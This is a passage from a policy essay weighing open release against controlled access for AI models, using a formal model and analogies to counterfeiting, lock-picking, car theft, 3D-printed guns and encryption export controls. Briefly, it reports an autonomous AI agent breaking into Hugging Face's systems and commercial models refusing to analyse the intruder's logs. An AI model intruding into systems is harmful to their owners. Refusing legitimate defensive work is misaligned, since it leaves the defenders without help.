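Release gives everyone the capability at once, but it only makes a difference to people who would otherwise still lack it. At time *t* it adds *q* × e^(−λ*t*) to a group's expected capability, where *q* is how useful the released model is to that group and λ is the rate at which the group would otherwise acquire the capability. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. Commey's model has no rate for opportunistic misusers and instead includes their misuse as a yearly cost. Suppose their rate is 0.05, because they hardly look for the capability, and that the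 released model is equally useful to everyone (*q* = 1).

| Group | Rate (λ) | Average wait | Discounted access under a restriction | Added by release, after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 13 months | 2.09 | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 17 months | 1.90 | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic misusers | 0.05 | 20 years | 0.36 | 0.95 |

Releasing the model would help an opportunistic misuser more than it would help an adversary and a defender combined. A restriction that barely slows a state hacking team may still stop nearly everyone who would attempt an attack only if it were easy. A critic of the restriction can, however, point to the first two rows, where adversaries are more likely than defenders to have found a substitute within the year, so withholding the model hurts defenders more than adversaries.

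The last row is sensitive to the assumption that the model is equally useful to everyone. If an opportunist can do only 30% as much with it as an expert, release adds 0.29, less than it adds to either of the others. This matches the lower edge of the Goldilocks zone, below which people can't apply what they are given. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, similarly argues that the largest open models need so much computing power and expertise that misuse will be concentrated among well-resourced attackers. Z.ai publishes such models and has an interest in the conclusion, but they do need a lot of hardware. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips for running Kimi K3. An opportunist who pays a hosting company needs none of them, though, so how useful a large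 model is to the least able depends heavily on whom the hosting companies accept as customers.

Commey gives further cases in which the simple account is wrong. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, then after a year the adversaries have gained 0.82 from release and the defenders 0.22, so publishing the model would mostly help the adversaries. Even adversaries who find substitutes quickly can gain more from release than defenders if the model is more useful for attack. With rates of 2 for adversaries and 0.5 for defenders, and a model five times as useful for attack as for defence, the adversaries gain 0.68 and the defenders 0.61. A long head start can also be of little use to defenders. If they need two years on average to deploy a protection and adversaries need three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start succeeds only about 11% of the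 time.

### When release beats control

Deciding whether to publish requires weighing the consequences of access as well as counting who gains it, because a hospital and a criminal would use it differently. Commey therefore scores each policy by its benefits, minus the harm people do under it and a one-time penalty for irreversible losses, such as losing the power to recall the model. In the simplest version, harm rises in proportion to the attackers' capability and falls in proportion to the defenders'.

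Let *G*(λ) be the score of release minus the score of control when sophisticated adversaries find substitutes at rate λ. Let *K* be the total discounted harm those adversaries would do if they had the capability from the first day. Then

*G*(λ) = *G*(0) + *K* × λ/(λ + ρ)

Here *G*(0) is the comparison when the adversaries could never find a substitute. The fraction λ/(λ + ρ) is the share of *K* that they will do despite the restriction. As they get faster the fraction approaches 1, and control prevents less and less. Release overtakes control at the threshold rate

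λ* = ρ × θ/(1 − θ), where θ = −*G*(0)/*K*

The threshold exists only if θ lies between 0 and 1, meaning that release is a bad idea when the adversaries have no other source and a good idea when they already have one.

Suppose the adversaries would do 100 units of harm with the capability, and the other effects of release come to a net gain of 25 (the gains to defenders and ordinary users, minus opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses). *G*(0) is then 25 − 100 = −75, θ is 0.75, and the threshold rate is 1.05. Release is better if the adversaries would find a substitute in less than about 11 months on average. If the other effects come to a gain of only 10, that limit falls to about four months. If they come to a loss of 10, θ is 1.1 and there is no threshold, so release would be the wrong choice even if every hostile state already had the capability. There is also no threshold if they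 come to a gain of more than 100, because release would then be justified however slow the adversaries were.

If determined attackers can get a capability elsewhere, releasing it doesn't add to the harm they can do. A critic who argues for release on this ground still has to show that defenders and ordinary users would gain more from release than opportunistic misusers would.

Defenders gain more when they help each other, for instance when one person's repair to a shared program protects everyone who uses it. In Commey's model, strengthening this effect lowers the threshold as long as release reaches more defenders than control does. With the baseline numbers, release reaches 87% of the possible defensive effort after allowing for the friction that safeguards cause, and controlled access reaches about 12%. These figures hold only if people who download a model do useful security work with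 it, and many will not.

### An adversary that already has a substitute

At the far end of the same scale, a hostile state already has an adequate substitute, which it may have built, stolen or downloaded. Restricting the model then changes nothing for that state. The comparison comes down to four quantities: the yearly harm that defenders could prevent with the model (*d*), its other yearly benefits (*b*), the extra opportunistic misuse each year (*m*), and the one-off irreversible cost (*I*). Release with safeguards is better when

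*b* + *d* − *m* > ρ × *I*

Restricting a capability that anyone can reproduce can still be justified, but only by the risk of opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses. A restriction can't affect a state that already has the capability, so an official who points to such a state has not given a reason for the restriction.

If a state builds or steals its substitute, the model stays with the state, and restricting the original leaves defenders without an equivalent. Defenders can also use a substitute that is a public download. Once GLM-5.2 was out, the imagined order limiting Claude Opus 4.6 to vetted customers would have left a capable hospital security team in much the same position as a capable attacker. The order would mostly have affected people who couldn't run GLM-5.2, couldn't find a host for it or weren't allowed to use it. These would have included opportunists, small defenders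 and companies whose lawyers rule out Chinese software.

### Safeguards that users can remove

Commey agrees with critics that skilled users can remove an open model's safeguards, but shows that default safeguards may still be worth having because they deter opportunists. The safeguards also slow defenders down, for instance by refusing to analyze a piece of malicious code, and make the model a little less useful to everyone else. They are worth having if the yearly harm they deter opportunists from doing is greater than the yearly losses from these two effects. If they also reduce irreversible harm, they are worth having even when the harm they deter is somewhat smaller than those losses.

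In Commey's baseline, *m* and δ are both 0.62, so the safeguards avert 0.38 units of harm a year. They also weaken defence, a loss of about 0.08, and reduce benefits by about 0.06. On these numbers, they would do more good than harm even if they deterred only a quarter of opportunistic misuse. If there is little such misuse to deter, they only inconvenience honest users, and publishing without them is better.

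The value of δ is hard to defend because an opportunist doesn't have to remove the safeguards personally. Tse and colleagues point out that one person can strip them out and distribute the altered AI model to many others. The deterrent then depends on whether the altered copy is as easy to find and run as the official one. If a popular website lists the two side by side, δ may be close to zero. Anyone relying on the formal model's result would have to test how safeguards affect careless users, in addition to the usual test of whether an expert can break them.

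### How much depends on the assumptions

To compare all four policies, Commey assumes that harm accelerates as attackers pull ahead of defenders, instead of rising proportionally. With the baseline inputs, a head start for defenders scores −1.07, publication with safeguards −1.11, controlled access −1.46 and publication with minimal restrictions −1.96. If adversaries have a substitute from the first day, the score for controlled access falls to about −1.95 and the scores for publication don't change. The best-scoring head start is 1.72 years, but the calculation only considered head starts of up to two years, and Commey warns against reading the result as a recommendation.

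A single set of invented inputs proves little, so Commey varied thirteen of them together across 2,048 combinations. Publication with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of the combinations, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publication with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. The share for controlled access changed a great deal with some inputs:

| Input | Control best, lowest quarter of the input's range | Control best, highest quarter |
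|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Adversaries' speed relative to defenders | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| Risk that the controlled system itself fails badly | 25.8% | 12.7% |

Over the ranges Commey chose, adversaries' speed, the usual focus of arguments about diffusion, mattered much less than the amount of opportunistic misuse, and less than the benefits people lose when a company keeps a model to itself. Even with the fastest adversaries, controlled access was still the best policy in about one in eight combinations of values.

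The percentages depend on the ranges Commey picked and are not probabilities. When Commey narrowed the ranges, controlled access ranked first in 7.7% of the combinations. With wider ranges it ranked first in 32.3%, almost as many as publication with safeguards (33.4%), and publication with minimal restrictions rose from 0.5% to 10.6%. An advocate could get a favorable figure for nearly any policy by choosing the ranges. The direction in which each input pushes the result is more trustworthy than the percentages, because most of those directions also follow from the algebra.

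Some of the structure of Commey's model is assumed too. A constant daily chance of finding a substitute fits a thief who might get lucky at any time. It fits a public release badly, because adversaries and defenders get the same AI model on the same day, and Commey acknowledges that the model rules out such shared events. Any advantage then goes to whoever can use the release sooner. The treatment of opportunists is more doubtful, because it assumes that controlled access keeps their misuse at 4% of its level under unprotected release forever, whatever appears elsewhere. A cheap website running a foreign AI model without safeguards could raise their rate from 0.05 to 1 within months. Releasing the original AI model would then add 0.37 after a year instead of 0.95, which would remove most of the remaining case for restricting it. Commey's model therefore probably overstates how long a restriction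 on one company keeps its value.

### What would have to be measured

Nobody has measured the inputs that matter most. Commey asks for the time sophisticated attackers need to find an adequate substitute by any route, and the time and cost for different kinds of defenders to get one they may legally use. The model also requires the time defenders take to turn access into working protection, the amount of useful defence that wider participation produces, and the rate at which a provider's safeguards block legitimate security work. The last inputs are the number of attackers who act only because a public release made it easy, and the harm they do.

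The lag between closed and open models doesn't measure how long a restriction delays a particular user. For hacking, AISI estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months, which covers only the time until a comparable open model was released. A well-equipped state team could probably use that model within days, which suggests a rate of at least 1.7 a year for capabilities that open models have matched, well above Commey's 0.95. For a capability they haven't matched, such as the browser attacks that Kimi K3 failed to complete, the lag doesn't show how long an adversary would wait. A hospital with no security staff may take years to use an open model after its release.

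A safeguard meant to stop attackers can also delay their victim. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, and its staff needed to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. The commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff finished the job on their own copy of GLM-5.2, an open model. Hugging Face did not name the providers or report how much time it lost, and Commey notes that a single case can't show how often this happens.

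Researchers have made more progress on how much a model helps than on how long people would otherwise wait. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an uplift study as a comparison of how people perform a task with an AI model and with a baseline such as ordinary internet access. Such a study estimates usefulness, *q*, for people who have agreed to try the task. It doesn't measure whether they would have tried on their own, which distinguishes a determined attacker from an opportunist. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) goes further by modelling attackers of different capability separately, from simple phishing to ransomware against small businesses. But it compares a world in which attackers make no significant use of AI with one in which they all use it fully, while a regulator deciding about one model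 would need to know how much that model adds to today's tools.

Opportunists are the hardest to count, because nobody records the attacks that a restriction kept them from attempting. The best available evidence comes from older technologies, where police and banks kept records while a tool that had required expertise went on sale in shops.

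## Counterfeiting and lock-picking: punishing the act

Central banks count the fake notes they find, so counterfeiting has better records than most crimes. Until the 1980s, making a passable fake banknote took an engraver, a printing press and years of practice. Then color copiers reached ordinary offices. By the late 1990s, someone with no training could use a scanner and inkjet printer costing a few hundred dollars to make a note that might get past a busy cashier in poor light. In 1995, less than 1% of the counterfeit money the US Secret Service recovered in the United States was made with digital equipment. By 2013, the share was about 60% of the roughly $88 million recovered, according to figures the agency gave Bloomberg in 2014.

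Counterfeit cash remains rare even though it has become cheap to make, so controls don't always fail when the thing they control becomes cheap. Ruth Judson and Richard Porter, economists who studied counterfeiting for the Federal Reserve, estimated that at most about one dollar note in 10,000 worldwide is counterfeit. For the euro, the European Central Bank's more recent *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) reports that 444,000 counterfeits were withdrawn during the year, or 14 for every million genuine notes, one of the lowest rates since the currency's launch. The 2024 count was 554,000, or 18 per million. Eunews' *False euros on the rise* (2025) put that at about 90,000 more than in 2023, an increase the bank explained as a recovery from exceptionally low numbers after the pandemic. The bank's breakdown by denomination implies that the 2025 fakes had a face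 value of about €23 million, or six or seven cents per person in the euro area.

These counts exclude fakes that nobody has noticed. A very good forgery could circulate for a while, but a large stock of undetected fakes is unlikely to have built up, because notes keep returning to banks, where sorting machines check them each time.

### What stands between the printer and the till

The oldest control on counterfeiting is to punish the act. Under US federal law, anyone who makes, passes or keeps counterfeit money with intent to defraud faces up to 20 years in prison. The law doesn't depend on the equipment used, so it covers an inkjet printer as well as an engraved plate. When Congress extended it to digital images of banknotes, it again required intent to defraud. The law is also easier to enforce than one against copying files, because a counterfeiter gains nothing from fake notes until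 somebody accepts them, and each time he spends one, a cashier may become suspicious or a camera may record him.

Other rules restrict materials and pictures. One company, Crane, has made the paper for American banknotes since 1879, and possessing similar paper without the Treasury's permission is a felony even if the owner didn't mean to cheat anyone. American rules let a magazine print a color picture of a dollar note only if the picture is one-sided and is either less than three-quarters or more than one and a half times the real size. The publisher must also destroy the files afterwards. The European Central Bank has similar rules for euro notes. Very few honest people need banknote paper or a life-size, two-sided picture of a $20 note, so these restrictions burden almost no one and would be worth having even if they prevented only a tiny fraction of counterfeiting.

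The anti-counterfeiting control most often cited as a model for AI is built into copiers, printers and software. In 1993 the central banks of the largest Western economies set up what became the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which now has more than thirty members. Makers of color copiers had begun to build in circuits that recognize banknotes and spoil the copy. The group then developed software that does a similar job on personal computers, and makers of printers and image-editing programs agreed to include it, though no law required it. The public learned of this in January 2004, when customers found that the new version of Adobe Photoshop would not open pictures of certain banknotes. An Adobe manager said the average customer would never come across the feature. Two months later the group announced its system and said the system could not track what anyone did with a computer.

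Some users objected that a company had altered a product they had paid for, at the request of central banks, without telling them. They had reason to be suspicious, since many color laser printers were also marking every page with a faint pattern that identified the machine. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, decoded one of these patterns in 2005. Investigators can use the pattern to trace a fake note, but they could use it equally well to trace an anonymous political leaflet.

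Counterfeit detection built into copiers is a default safeguard. A determined counterfeiter can find equipment without it, just as an expert can strip the protections from an open-weight model. The detection stops opportunistic misusers, such as an office worker who wonders after hours whether the machine can copy a twenty-dollar bill. When the copy fails, most such people presumably give up.

Central banks also changed the notes. In 1996 the United States issued its first thoroughly redesigned $100 note since the 1920s, with a watermark and ink that changes color as the note tilts. It added a woven ribbon with moving images in 2013. A scanner records a flat picture from one angle, so it can't capture features that people check by touching the note, tilting it or holding it up to the light. The European Central Bank tells the public to "feel, look and tilt" when checking euro notes.

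Redesigned notes help only if people check them. European Union law requires banks and other businesses that handle cash professionally to check the notes they put back into circulation and to hand over any fakes. The European Central Bank tests the machines they use for this. Germany's central bank, the Deutsche Bundesbank, reminds the public in *Fewer counterfeits in circulation* that nobody replaces a counterfeit note, so whoever is holding it when somebody notices loses the money. This rule is hard on honest shopkeepers, but it gives everyone who accepts cash a reason to check it.

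### Which layer deserves the credit

Nobody has run an experiment that separates these controls, but the fakes offer evidence. The European Central Bank reports that most have no security features or only very poor imitations of them. Cheap printers let more people make something that looks like a banknote from a distance, but not one that would fool someone who looked at it for ten seconds, which a counterfeiter needs to pass many notes. A good banknote still isn't reproducible in the strongest sense of the word. This favors the redesigned notes and the checks over the restrictions on copying, since people plainly still copy notes.

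Canada comes closest to a test. In 2001 police arrested Wesley Weber, an Ontario man who had used computers and inkjet printers to make $100 notes so convincing that many shops had stopped taking genuine ones. Counterfeiting continued to rise and peaked in 2004, when the Bank of Canada counted about 470 fakes per million notes. That year it began issuing notes with a metallic stripe and other new features. It also trained retailers to check them, and the police set up specialist teams. By 2010 the rate was below 50 per million, although printers had become better and cheaper throughout. The Bank of Canada credits the combination of measures, and the timing doesn't support a more specific conclusion. Canada's experience shows that a central bank can bring counterfeiting back down while copying technology improves.

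Germany's Bundesbank found 64,878 counterfeit coins in the first half of 2026, 8.6% more than in the previous six months, and 91% of them were €2 coins. It withdrew only about 30,000 counterfeit notes in the same period, according to Central Banking's *Germany sees surge in €100 fakes amid overall counterfeit decline* (2026). Office printers can't make coins, so if cheap copying were the main cause of counterfeiting, there should be fewer fake coins than fake notes. Cashiers rarely look at a €2 coin, which may be why it is worth forging despite its low value. Coins also have fewer features to check, so the comparison suggests that checking matters but doesn't prove it.

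German figures also suggest that counterfeiters adjust. The total number of fake notes fell by 4.3%, but the number of fake €100 notes rose by 61%. Central banks therefore have to keep redesigning notes for as long as people use them.

The evidence is weakest for banknote detection in copiers and software, because nobody can count the notes that a copier refused to print. Hundreds of thousands of fakes still appear each year, so detection does not stop serious counterfeiters. It is still defensible because it barely affects honest users and probably discourages some of the least committed counterfeiters. But this defence depends on honest people rarely needing to copy banknotes, so it may not apply to other things a machine could refuse to copy.

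### Hobbs, Blaze and the case for telling everyone

Unlike a counterfeiter, a burglar who picks a lock doesn't need a cashier to accept anything, so police have fewer chances to catch him. Yet the law leaves the skill itself almost entirely unrestricted. Hobby clubs teach lock-picking and hold contests, video channels about it have millions of viewers, and a beginner's set of tools costs about as much as a meal for two. Many people can open a cheap padlock after an afternoon's practice. Good locks still take real skill, so lock-picking is reproducible in the strongest sense only against the worst locks.

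This openness was controversial at first. At the Great Exhibition in London in 1851, the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs opened a well-known lock by the English firm Chubb in about 25 minutes. He then took on a lock that the Bramah company had displayed in its Piccadilly window for decades, with a reward of 200 guineas for anyone who could pick it. He won the money after about 51 hours of work spread over 16 days. Critics complained that he was teaching burglars how to pick locks.

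The *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), which Charles Tomlinson compiled largely from Hobbs's material, answers the objection that discussing a lock's flaws helps thieves. Its reply is still the standard argument for disclosing security flaws. "Rogues are very keen in their profession", it says, and they know more about it than locksmiths could teach them. If a lock is weaker than people believe, its honest owners need to know, because dishonest people will probably be the first to use the knowledge.

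Hobbs had a financial stake in the matter, since he had come to London to sell an American company's locks and soon opened his own lock business there. His argument also applies to professional criminals, who look for such knowledge and find it quickly, but not to someone who had never thought of picking a lock until he read about it. But the Bramah lock resisted an expert for 51 hours, and no burglar could hope to work undisturbed for that long. The publicity must therefore have taught locksmiths and their customers much more than it taught thieves.

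Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher at AT&T, tested the argument again in 2003. Large buildings often have a master-key system, in which each tenant's key opens one door and the manager's key opens them all. Blaze's paper *Rights Amplification in Master-Keyed Mechanical Locks* showed that an ordinary tenant could work out the master key cheaply and with little skill. AT&T warned law enforcement agencies before newspapers reported the finding. Many locksmiths were furious, and some told Blaze that the trade had known of the weakness for years and had kept it quiet for good reason.

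Blaze thought this justified publishing. If locksmiths knew, dishonest people had probably heard too, while the building managers who had bought the systems had not. His critics could answer that bored students had not heard either. Both points are right. Publication did little for a professional thief with contacts in the trade, but it informed the managers and the students, and whether it did more good than harm depends on what each group did next.

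Nobody measured that. The remedies were expensive and slow, since replacing a university's locks may take years. But the attack required a legitimate key to the building, which limited the number of suspects, and the law already punished anyone who used a copied master key to steal.

### Laws about tools

Most American states allow people to own lock picks. California, for example, makes possessing them a crime only if the person intends to break in. Virginia goes further and treats possession of burglary tools by anyone except a licensed dealer as initial evidence of criminal intent, which the owner must then rebut.

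Diffusion weakens a presumption like Virginia's mainly by increasing the number of honest people who own lock picks, since burglars could always get them. Suppose 20 burglars and five hobbyists in a town own picks. Someone caught with picks is then a burglar four times out of five, and an officer has good reason to be suspicious. If the hobby grows to 1,980 people, the same suspicion will be wrong 99 times in 100, even though the number of burglars hasn't changed. A presumption that was reasonable while picks were rare can become unjust because law-abiding people started buying them.

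Federal law also bars anyone from mailing lock-picking tools except to locksmiths, lock makers and distributors, car makers and dealers, and people who repossess cars. The rule applies only to the US Postal Service, so a shop can send the same tools to a hobbyist or a burglar by private courier. The rule is one of the few controls that fit the critics' description almost perfectly, because it slightly inconveniences honest buyers and stops nobody who can use another carrier.

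The United Kingdom has moved towards stricter laws on car-theft tools. Thieves use electronic devices to get into keyless vehicles. According to the Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025), owning these devices was not in itself illegal, and the police had to rely on the older offence of "going equipped" for theft. That offence applies only away from home, so it was of little use against someone who kept the devices at home.

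The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates two new offences, each with a maximum sentence of five years. The first covers possessing an electronic device in circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion that someone will use it to steal a vehicle or its contents. The second covers importing, making, adapting or supplying a device in such circumstances. A defendant has a defence if he neither intended nor suspected such a use. Once he produces enough evidence to raise that defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

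Parliament passed the Act at the end of April but left the starting date of the offences to the Home Secretary. The Act's official text marks them as prospective, meaning that they have not begun, and the law firm DWF's mid-2026 guide to the remaining steps, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, still listed them as awaiting commencement. Part of the press nevertheless treated the ban as already in force. Auto Express' *Keyless car theft devices outlawed at last* said that possession was now illegal, and Insurance Edge's *Thatcham Research welcomes new offences on car theft tech devices* (2026) also described the laws as in effect.

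These offences may hold up better than a ban on lock picks. Few people outside the motor trade and security research have a lawful use for the devices they cover, so possession is still fairly good evidence of criminal intent. The offences also don't depend on keeping the devices scarce. Thatcham Research, an organization funded by British insurers, welcomed them even though it blames organized gangs for most vehicle thefts, and gangs will find suppliers despite the law. It values the power to arrest a suspect before he takes a car. But locksmiths and researchers could face trial because an officer found their equipment suspicious, and they would then need evidence to explain it.

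There is very little evidence that any of these rules reduces theft. American states with stricter rules on lock picks differ from the others in too many ways for a simple comparison to mean much. The FBI's figures for 2019 show that about 56% of burglaries involved forced entry and about 38% involved entry without force, such as through an unlocked door, but they don't record how many burglars picked a lock. A burglar who can kick in a door or find one open has little need to pick a lock. Controls on picks may therefore fail mainly because burglars seldom pick locks, rather than because lock-picking has spread.

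### The Hyundai and Kia fix

There is much better evidence about changing what thieves attack. Hyundai and Kia were slow to fit American cars with electronic immobilizers, which stop the engine from starting without the right key. In the 2015 model year, 26% of their models had one as standard, compared with 96% of other manufacturers' models. From about 2020, thefts of these cars rose steeply, partly because people posted instructions on social media. The weakness had existed for years without attracting unusual attention, until opportunists, including teenagers with no experience, learned of it from short videos.

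The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* reports that theft claims for the two brands in the second half of 2023 were more than 11 times as frequent as in the first half of 2020, and more than eight times as frequent as claims for other brands.

Since the viewers could not unlearn what they had seen, Hyundai and Kia began offering a free software upgrade in February 2023. Once a driver locks an upgraded car with its remote control, the engine won't start without the key in the ignition. The companies also gave owners a window sticker to warn off thieves.

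They then gave the identification numbers of the eligible cars to the Highway Loss Data Institute, the insurance institute's sister organization, which matched them with insurers' records. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) compares upgraded and non-upgraded cars of model years 2011 to 2022 in calendar years 2023 and 2024. It measures claims per 1,000 insured vehicle years, where a vehicle year is one car insured for a year. The statistical model adjusts for the make, model and age of the car, the state and how many vehicles are registered nearby, the driver's age, sex and marital status, the size of the deductible, and the month.

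Upgraded cars had 46% fewer theft claims, with an uncertainty range of about 45% to 47% within the model. Thefts of the whole car, rather than its parts or contents, were 52% lower. Vandalism claims were 50% higher, probably because thieves who didn't notice the upgrade broke a window or damaged the steering column before giving up.

The study's main weakness is that owners chose whether to get the upgrade. People who take a car to the dealer for a security fix may also park it more carefully, and the model can't adjust for habits that insurers don't record. If so, 46% overstates the effect of the software. The study could also understate the effect, because thieves who have heard that many Hyundais are fixed may avoid all of them, which would protect the cars without the fix too.

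Something like this seems to have happened. The first version of the study, Highway Loss Data Institute (2024), found a 53% reduction in theft claims. The estimate later fell to 48% and then 46%, as thefts of non-upgraded cars declined too. By December 2024, theft claims for the eligible cars had fallen about 70% from their mid-2023 peak, to 10 or 11 per 1,000 vehicle years, but the average for all manufacturers was under three.

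The upgrade can't have caused all of that decline directly, because only about 40% of the eligible cars had received it by then. If those cars were otherwise at the same risk as the rest, a 46% reduction among them would lower the total by about 18%. To explain the remainder, the institute suggests that the upgrade and greater awareness of it deterred thieves in general, but the craze may also have passed, or the police may have arrested the most active thieves. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

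An older European study has a stronger design because owners did not choose whether their new cars had immobilizers. The European Union has required them in all new cars since 1998, and the economists Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard used this rule to compare cars in the Netherlands by year of manufacture. They estimated that it reduced car theft by well over a third, even after allowing for thieves who turned to older cars without the device. An immobilizer works even against a thief who knows how to start a car without a key, so the spread of that knowledge doesn't weaken the case for requiring one.

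In both cases someone had to pay for the change, and the vulnerable stock took years to replace. Almost two years after a free fix became available for Hyundais and Kias, fewer than half of the eligible cars had it. Software updates can reach computers much faster, but much of the software in hospitals and factories is poorly maintained.

### Teaching 3D printers to refuse gun parts

Several American lawmakers now want to copy the banknote system. People use 3D printers to make parts for guns without serial numbers, known as ghost guns. According to PBS's *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns*, police sent federal authorities almost 27,500 privately made guns linked to crimes in 2023, up from about 1,600 six years earlier. The federal report behind these figures doesn't separate printed guns from those assembled from kits or made in other ways, so it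 is unclear how many a printer control could affect. Police believe the killer of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in 2024 probably used a printed gun.

Existing laws mostly regulate the guns rather than the printers. Seventeen states regulate or ban 3D-printed firearms, according to the Syracuse Law Review's *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*. New York was the first to regulate the printers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its law on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget, the trade site 3DPrint.com reports in *As California Debates AB 2047, New York's Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*. Software would compare every design sent to a printer with a library of firearm parts and reject those that are too similar. A panel of experts must first set a standard. The requirement will not begin until 2029, and Fortune (2026) reports that it may start later if the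 panel decides the technology isn't yet feasible.

California's 3D printer bill, AB 2047, passed the state Senate by 30 votes to 10 and the Assembly by 60 to 18 (Fabbaloo, *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor's Decision*, 2026), and became law on 26 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *AB 2047*, 2026). It also makes it a crime to knowingly disable or get round the blocking technology with the intent that the law specifies.

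The California rule has no firm starting date. According to *Leading the Way*, by Moms Demand Action, which supports the rule, the standards body ASTM must act first. The state's Department of Justice then has two years to adopt performance standards, and manufacturers get further time before the rule applies to retail sales. The rule covers future sales of consumer printers, not machines people already own. At the end of 2026, neither state requires printers to block anything.

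The technology site Notebookcheck reports that critics compare the rules to censorship, expect the software to block harmless objects that look like gun parts, and worry that sending designs away for automated analysis would expose people's creative work. The last objection depends on where the check runs. Banknote detection runs inside the copier or the program and doesn't send data elsewhere, but a library of gun parts that changes every week would be easier to maintain on a company's servers. Requiring the check to run on the printer itself would address much of the privacy objection, but the library would have to be smaller and updated less often.

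False alarms are a harder problem, and here the comparison with banknotes fails. A central bank designs its own notes, can add machine-readable marks to them, and issues only a few designs in a decade. Designers of gun parts have no reason to mark them and can change their shape at any time. Many harmless brackets, tubes and springs also look like gun parts, while very few harmless objects look like a €50 note.

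Even a small error rate could make most of a filter's refusals mistakes. Suppose people in a state print 10 million objects a year, of which 1,000 are gun parts. A filter that catches 90% of the gun parts and wrongly rejects one in a thousand harmless objects would block 900 gun parts and about 10,000 harmless objects, so more than nine in ten refusals would be mistakes. Loosening the filter would reduce these mistakes but let through more of the altered designs.

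The rules could still stop some people. A teenager who downloads a popular gun design and sends it unchanged to a new printer is like the office worker with the twenty, and a simple filter would probably stop him. According to the Syracuse Law Review, manufacturers may put the technology in every printer they sell because New York and California are such large markets. But a careful builder can keep an old printer, buy a used one or assemble one from parts, and could easily find altered designs.

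Copier detection has the same weakness, but a counterfeiter who gets past it still has to persuade a cashier to take the note, while someone who prints a working gun doesn't need anyone to accept it. Special paper, redesigned notes and shopkeepers who check for fakes also help stop counterfeiting. The filter would have to stop gun printing on its own, and New York's panel has not yet established that it can.

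## Export controls on encryption

Encryption software can be copied for free once it exists, whereas each forged banknote or printed gun part has to be made individually. The United States still spent most of the 1990s trying to keep strong encryption from leaving the country, and that effort is a good test of what a control on copies can achieve.

The government wanted to keep reading foreign messages. A State Department official told a federal court that the spread of encryption would help foreign intelligence targets hide vital information from the United States. The official mentioned terrorists and drug smugglers as well as foreign armies. Outsiders could not check how much harm the controls prevented, because intelligence agencies don't reveal which messages they can and can't read.

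### Export-grade products

An encryption program scrambles a message with a key, which is a string of binary digits. An eavesdropper who finds no flaw in the method has to try the possible keys one by one. Each extra digit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work to find as a 40-bit key.

Until the end of 1996, encryption was on the US Munitions List, and the State Department licensed its export under the rules for weapons. From 1992 the government quickly approved exports of mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. American companies therefore built weakened versions of their products, which became known as "export grade". Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered 128-bit keys to Americans and 40-bit keys to everyone else. Users had to take extra steps to show they were entitled to the strong version, so many Americans ended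 up with the weak one. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took about eight days to find the key to a message sent with the export version, using spare time on some 120 workstations and a few larger machines.

On 15 November 1996 President Clinton ordered that civilian encryption move from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's export list. The department's Bureau of Export Administration carried out the order on 30 December with the rule *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). Companies still needed a licence to export encryption to any country except Canada, but the rule allowed some exceptions. Mass-market software with 40-bit keys could qualify after a one-time review that might take only seven days. For two years, companies could also export products with moderately strong 56-bit keys if they promised to work on "key recovery", which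 would let officials with legal authority obtain the readable text without the user's knowledge. The bureau renewed this permission every six months, and only for companies that kept to their plans.

In September 1998 the government announced that it would stop requiring exporters of 56-bit products to promise key recovery. Two months earlier, the Electronic Frontier Foundation had found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The government was also exempting more groups of users from the controls. According to *Encryption*, a chapter of the Bureau of Export Administration's 1999 report on foreign policy controls, banks could give customers home-banking software with keys of any length from May 1997. In 1998 officials allowed exports of strong encryption to banks in 45 countries, then to companies protecting medical and business data. By granting these exemptions,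 officials conceded that weak encryption left law-abiding people exposed.

### What export law does when goods are available abroad

Export law already addressed the argument from diffusion. Under the idea of foreign availability, the government should reconsider a control when foreign buyers can get comparable goods elsewhere. *The Export Administration Act of 1979* barred the President from controlling goods that were available without restriction from foreign sources, in sufficient quantity and at similar quality to make the control ineffective. The President could keep such a control only with evidence that lifting it would damage national security or foreign policy.

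The same export office, renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2002, still has the procedure for controls based on national security in its regulations. *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* lets anyone submit a claim that an item is available abroad. Foreign catalogues, technical articles and photographs all count as evidence. A company denied a licence on national security grounds has 90 days to make such a claim about that sale. Committees of technical advisers may also certify that an item is available, and the Secretary of Commerce may start an assessment unprompted.

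The assessors consider whether the country can actually get the item, whether the source is outside the United States, whether the supply is large enough to make the control ineffective, and whether the quality is comparable. Congress told the Secretary to accept an applicant's reasonable evidence unless reliable evidence contradicted it, which put much of the burden of proof on the government.

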